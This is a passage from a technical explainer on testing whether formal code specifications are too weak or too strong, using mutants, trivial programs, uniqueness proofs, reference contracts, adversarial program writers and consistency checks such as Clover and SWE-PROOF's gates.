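Ma and colleagues used this check for every formal specification in SWE-PROOF. If a fix repaired several separate behaviours, they prepared one faulty version for each behaviour. They prepared 1,709 faulty versions for SWE-bench Verified, and all of them failed as they should.

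A contract that rejects the old code can still accept much worse programs. In the Matplotlib specification, for example, the clause requiring every point to be inside the box rejects the old code, but on its own it would accept a box that is too large by any amount.

### Mutants and the kill rate

A tool can test a contract against many wrong programs by generating altered versions of a correct program, called mutants, and checking each one against the contract. The kill rate is the share of mutants that the contract rejects. If a mutant survives, either the contract is too weak or the mutant is still correct.

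The loop in the verified `Max` is short enough to work through by hand:

```
m := a[0];
var i := 1;
while i < |a| {
  if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

Replacing each of the two comparisons with the other five comparison operators, and the plus sign with minus or times, gives 12 mutants:

| What the mutant does | Changes that cause it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Still returns the maximum | `i != \|a\|`; `a[i] >= m` | 2 |
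| Returns the first element | `i > \|a\|`; `a[i] == m` | 2 |
| Returns the last element | `a[i] != m` | 1 |
| Returns the minimum | `a[i] < m`; `a[i] <= m` | 2 |
| Reads outside the array | `i <= \|a\|`; `i >= \|a\|`; `i == \|a\|`; `i - 1` | 4 |
| Never ends | `i * 1` | 1 |

The one-clause contract rejects the five mutants that return the first element, the last or the minimum, because each can return a number smaller than some element of the array. Dafny rejects another five under any contract, because they read outside the array or never terminate. Together, these make up 10 of the 12 mutants, a kill rate of 83%. The full contract has the same kill rate, because the two remaining mutants are correct programs.

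A specification can reject every small mutant that behaves differently from the correct program and still accept a useless program. For example, a contract for a function that finds the maximum of an array might require only that the result be no smaller than any element. A program that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values satisfies this contract, because that sum is never smaller than any element. But for [3, 7, 5] it returns 15 instead of 7. Also requiring the result to be an element of the array rejects this program.

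This result depends on which mutants the tool generates. If the tool also replaced `m := a[i]` with `m := a[i] + 1`, the mutant would return 8 for [3, 7, 5], and its survival would reveal the missing clause. Changing the output directly, as Lahiri's script does, would reveal it too. A team that reports a kill rate should say which changes it tried.

A verifier can also reject a mutant because the loop invariants, which were written for the original program, don't fit the mutant, even if its results satisfy the contract. A safer way to confirm a rejection is to find an input on which the mutant's output breaks the postcondition. Ma and colleagues ran a related check in their two Lean-based systems, using wrong programs written by language models and requiring such an input for each one.

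In the mutation check, the verifier had to reject at least 80% of the mutants for each specification. The threshold was below 100% because a mutant may change only something that the specification deliberately leaves open, and a contract that rejected it would be too strong. Across all the specifications, the verifier rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants (98.8%), and 211 passed. The reported rate of 99.17% leaves out the remaining 83.

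### A fixed set of trivial programs

The sum of absolute values is an unlikely product of a mutation tool, but it is easy to think of once and reuse. A team can keep a short list of trivial programs for each common type and try all of them on every new contract. The formulas for constant programs and unchanged inputs cover the two simplest entries. For a function from an array to a number, the list might look like this:

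| Program | Output for [3, 7, 5] | At least every element | Is an element | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0 | 0 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Return the first element | 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the last element | 5 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the minimum | 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Return the sum of absolute values | 15 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
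| Return the largest 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | Accepts, if elements are 32-bit | Rejects | Rejects |

The last row matters in Verus because Rust's integer types have an upper limit, and a program that always returns that limit satisfies the one-clause contract. No constant program satisfies it in Dafny, because Dafny's `int` type has no upper limit.

The test requires only the contract and the list of simple programs. Most contracts reject most of these programs on a handful of inputs, without a proof. If a program satisfies the postcondition on every input tried, the verifier can check whether it does so on all inputs. If it does, the contract is nearly always too weak, unless the task is so simple that the program solves it.

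Testing a specification against a list of wrong programs reveals only the gaps that those programs exploit. A sorting contract that requires the right order, length and set of values would probably pass, even though it accepts [1, 2, 2] as the sorted form of [1, 1, 2]. A program that makes this mistake has to do most of the sorting correctly, so it is unlikely to be on the list.

### A proof that only one output is allowed

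If a task has one right answer for each input, a verifier can check that the contract allows no more than one:

∀x, y, z: pre(x) ∧ post(x, y) ∧ post(x, z) ⇒ y = z

If y and z both satisfy the full contract of `Max` for the same input, then y ≤ z, because y is an element and z is at least as large as every element. By the same argument z ≤ y, so the two are equal. The proof fails for the one-clause contract, which permits both y = 7 and z = 8. A proof covers every permitted input, whereas the search for a second output covers only the examples.

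*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof of this kind to score specifications without a reference. In its example, a method should return the larger of two integers a and b, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. A small Dafny method picks any value that satisfies the postcondition, calls the real method, and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny can't prove the assertion, so the specification gets no credit. Dafny ignores the real method's body here too, so the assertion compares two outputs that the contract allows, although the paper presents it as a comparison between the contract and the code. The test can therefore be run before anyone writes the program.

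A proof that a contract allows at most one output for each input will still succeed if no output can satisfy the contract or if the precondition excludes every input. Checking the contract against a few known right answers is enough to expose both mistakes. The proof also doesn't show whether the allowed output is the one the user wanted. If the user wanted the maximum, for example, a contract for the minimum would pass too.

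When a task has several right answers, a proof that the specification allows only one output for each input should fail. The two outputs in the counterexample are worth showing to the user, who can say whether both are acceptable.

### Implication to and from a reference contract

If a trusted contract already exists, a verifier can use it as a reference and check whether its postcondition and the new one imply each other. If the new postcondition doesn't imply the reference, it allows outputs that the reference forbids and is probably too weak. If the reference doesn't imply the new postcondition, the new one is probably too strong. The full contract for `Max` implies the one-clause version, but the one-clause version doesn't imply the full contract, because an output of 8 satisfies only the one-clause version.

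Comparing a specification with a reference is reliable only if the reference is correct. Feng and colleagues compared 188 of their generated specifications with VERINA's references and proved 150 of them equivalent. They inspected the other 38 by hand and found the reference at fault in 16 cases and their own specification at fault in 5. Most of the rest differed harmlessly in their preconditions. Testing VERINA's references on the benchmark's own examples took nine minutes and found 13 faulty ones, while the equivalence proofs took about eight hours and helped raise the total to 16.

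Someone requesting a new function has no reference specification to compare theirs with. If they had one, they would use it as the contract. They can have a second model write a specification from the same request, without seeing the first, and then try to prove that the two are equivalent. Neither is authoritative, so a failed proof doesn't show which one is wrong, but it does show which part to check.

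### An adversary paid to write a wrong program

A fixed list can't anticipate every gap, so the next step is to have an adversary look for them. The adversary receives the request and the contract, and tries to write a program that passes verification but that a reader of the request would call wrong. Because it succeeds only by producing such a program, it is more reliable than a model that only judges the specification. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a model used that way accepted about a quarter of the faulty specifications.

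Ma and colleagues publish all twenty attacks on one contract. It is the Nagini contract for the one-line Django fix that clears an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. Among other things, the attackers' programs:

- skipped the reset, as the original bug did;
- cleared the identifier only when it wasn't zero;
- retried the deletion after the database had refused it;
- deleted the neighbouring row when the identifier was the largest possible one;
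- did the job correctly and then looped for ever.

The verifier rejected all of these. Another program couldn't be translated into a form it accepts, and one passed. The program that passed clears the identifier before the deletion and restores it if the database rejects the deletion. When the researchers turned it into a patch, it also passed the task's hidden tests, so it was a correct alternative and didn't reveal a gap in the contract.

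An earlier version of this contract had failed the test because two wrong programs satisfied it by reading the database's own counters, which the real code could read only with an extra query. Ma and colleagues rewrote the contract so that no implementation has permission to read the counters, which excluded every program of that kind. If they had instead added a clause against each program, the next attacker could have found a slight variation that passed.

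A new function has no hidden tests to show whether a program that verifies is wrong, so the user has to decide, which is usually easy when they can see an input and the program's output. If an adversary finds no such wrong program within its budget, one may still exist. The adversary may also misread the request in the same way as the contract's author, and then the programs it considers wrong will be ones the contract already rejects.

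### Inputs on which two readings differ

None of the methods so far can find a misreading that everyone involved shares unless the user supplies the examples. Users often can't check a formal contract, but they can say what they want for a particular input. The useful inputs are those on which two plausible readings give different results.

Asking the user for the expected output on [−5, 3] can show what they meant by "the largest number in the array". The answer is 3 if they meant the greatest value and −5 if they meant the number furthest from zero. Asking about [3, 7, 5] is less useful because nearly any reading gives 7. To find useful inputs automatically, a tool can compare contracts for two readings and search for an input and output that one contract accepts and the other rejects. A failed attempt to prove the contracts equivalent sometimes produces such an example.

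The ambiguous request to remove duplicates also occurs in Lahiri's dataset, where GPT-4 wrote a contract for the wrong reading. The two readings give different results for any list with a repeated number, so one question about such a list would have settled which was meant. TiCoder, a research tool for interactive code generation, asks this kind of question by proposing a test and letting the user say whether the behaviour is what they meant.

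Zeng and colleagues propose translating the finished specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. The translation is easier to read than Dafny, but a general description can repeat the ambiguity of the original request. For example, "Removes the duplicates" would accurately summarize a contract for either reading of the request. Their experiments also used a model in place of the user, so they don't show how well people catch mistakes this way.

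The method works only if the user or a model produces the second reading. If neither comes up with an array containing negative numbers, the question of how to handle them is never raised.

### Clover's consistency checks

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, check three things against one another: the code, its formal contract, and a description in ordinary language. There is one check in each direction for each pair:

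| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contract | Dafny verifies the code against the contract |
| Contract | Code | A model writes new code from the contract, and a script compares its outputs with the original's |
| Contract | Description | A model writes a new description, and a model compares the two |
| Description | Contract | A model writes a new contract, and Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent |
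| Description | Code | A model writes new code, and a script compares outputs |
| Code | Description | A model writes a new description, and a model compares the two |

Clover accepts a program only if all six checks pass. Using GPT-4 on a small set of textbook programs, it accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing collection.

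The one-clause contract for `Max` shows why one check is not enough. The check in the second row is meant to catch weak contracts, because a model shouldn't be able to reconstruct the code from a weak one. But a model given "at least as large as every element" may well infer that the result should be the maximum and write the right program anyway. The check in the fourth row is more likely to catch the gap, because a model given "returns the maximum value in the array" should write both clauses, and Dafny would then fail to prove its contract equivalent to the one-clause version.

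Clover can't detect an error shared by the description, the contract and the program. Suppose the user says "remove the duplicates" and wants every number that appears more than once removed entirely, but the agent writes all three parts to keep one copy of each number. The parts agree and pass every check. Using the user's own words as the description helps only if they are precise, and Sun and colleagues assume that each part determines a unique result for every input.

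### SWE-PROOF's gates

The pipeline that built SWE-PROOF is the fullest combination of these methods so far. A specification enters the benchmark only after passing up to thirteen checks, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Verifier runs | A reference implementation and one that mirrors the maintainers' fix both verify. The old code fails, enough mutants fail, and a suite of labelled programs all get the right verdict. |
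| Runs of the real project | The patch passes the hidden tests. The axioms hold for the functions they describe, and the reference implementation gives the same results as the patched code. |
| Scans of the files | The task is unchanged, the proof uses no escape hatches, and the specification doesn't reveal the fix. |
| Adversarial audits | Attackers find no unjustified step between the formal model and the patch, no wrong program that verifies, no conflict with the issue, and no way to reconstruct the fix. |

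The agents that write a specification see the maintainers' fix, but the attackers don't, because an agent that has seen the fix can't judge whether the specification reveals it. When an attack succeeds, the specification is revised and the attack is added to the suite of labelled programs, so later versions of the specification have to reject it too.

That suite contains about 15,600 wrong programs, which must fail verification, and about 7,850 correct ones, which must pass. Many of the correct programs work differently from the reference, so they reveal specifications that are too strong. Running the suite took 87 hours of verifier time, compared with 8.4 hours to verify the specifications themselves.

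Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no check can guarantee that a specification matches an informal request. Their pipeline also starts from a known correct patch, which provides the reference implementation, the mutants and the hidden tests. That is reasonable for a benchmark, and the results show how much a correct specification can help, but a person delegating a new function has neither the patch nor the materials that come from it.

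### An order of checks for a new function

Most of the methods remain available without a correct program:

| Method | Needed in advance | Usable for a new function? |
|---|---|---|
| Known outputs | A few inputs with right answers | Yes |
| Faulty earlier version | The old code | No, only for a change to existing code |
| Program mutants | A correct program | No |
| Trivial programs | A list of them | Yes |
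| Proof of a single output | Nothing but the contract | Yes, if each input has one right answer |
| Reference contract | A trusted contract | No, though an independent second contract helps |
| Adversary | The request and someone to judge its programs | Yes |
| Inputs that separate two readings | Two readings and the user | Yes |
| Clover | Code, contract and description | Only after the code exists |

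Mutating the agent's finished program can still be useful, even before anyone knows whether the program is correct. If a mutant passes the contract but gives different results from the original, that points to behaviour the contract doesn't determine.

For a new function, it makes sense to start with the cheap checks and those that need the user's knowledge:

1. Before anyone writes the contract, write down five to ten inputs with the answers you want. Include the smallest permitted input and any special cases. For `Max`, these might be [4], [−5, −3], [2, 2] and [3, 7, 5].
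2. Check that the precondition permits every input and that the postcondition accepts every answer. A failure means that the contract is too strong or an example is wrong.
3. Check that the contract forces each answer, using assertions in Dafny or a search for a second output. This is where the one-clause contract for `Max` fails.
4. Try the list of trivial programs. Add a clause, or rewrite the contract, for any that pass.
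5. If each input should have one right answer, ask for a proof that the contract allows only one. If the proof fails, look for two outputs that the contract allows and decide whether you would accept both.
6. Have a second model write a contract from the request alone, and look for inputs on which the two contracts disagree. Choose the result you want for each, and add it to the examples.
7. Give an adversary the request, the contract and a fixed budget, and ask for a wrong program that verifies. Judge any program it finds by its output on a concrete input.
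8. After every change to the contract, rerun the examples and all the wrong programs collected so far. When they all get the right verdict, lock the contract and give it to the agent together with the original request.
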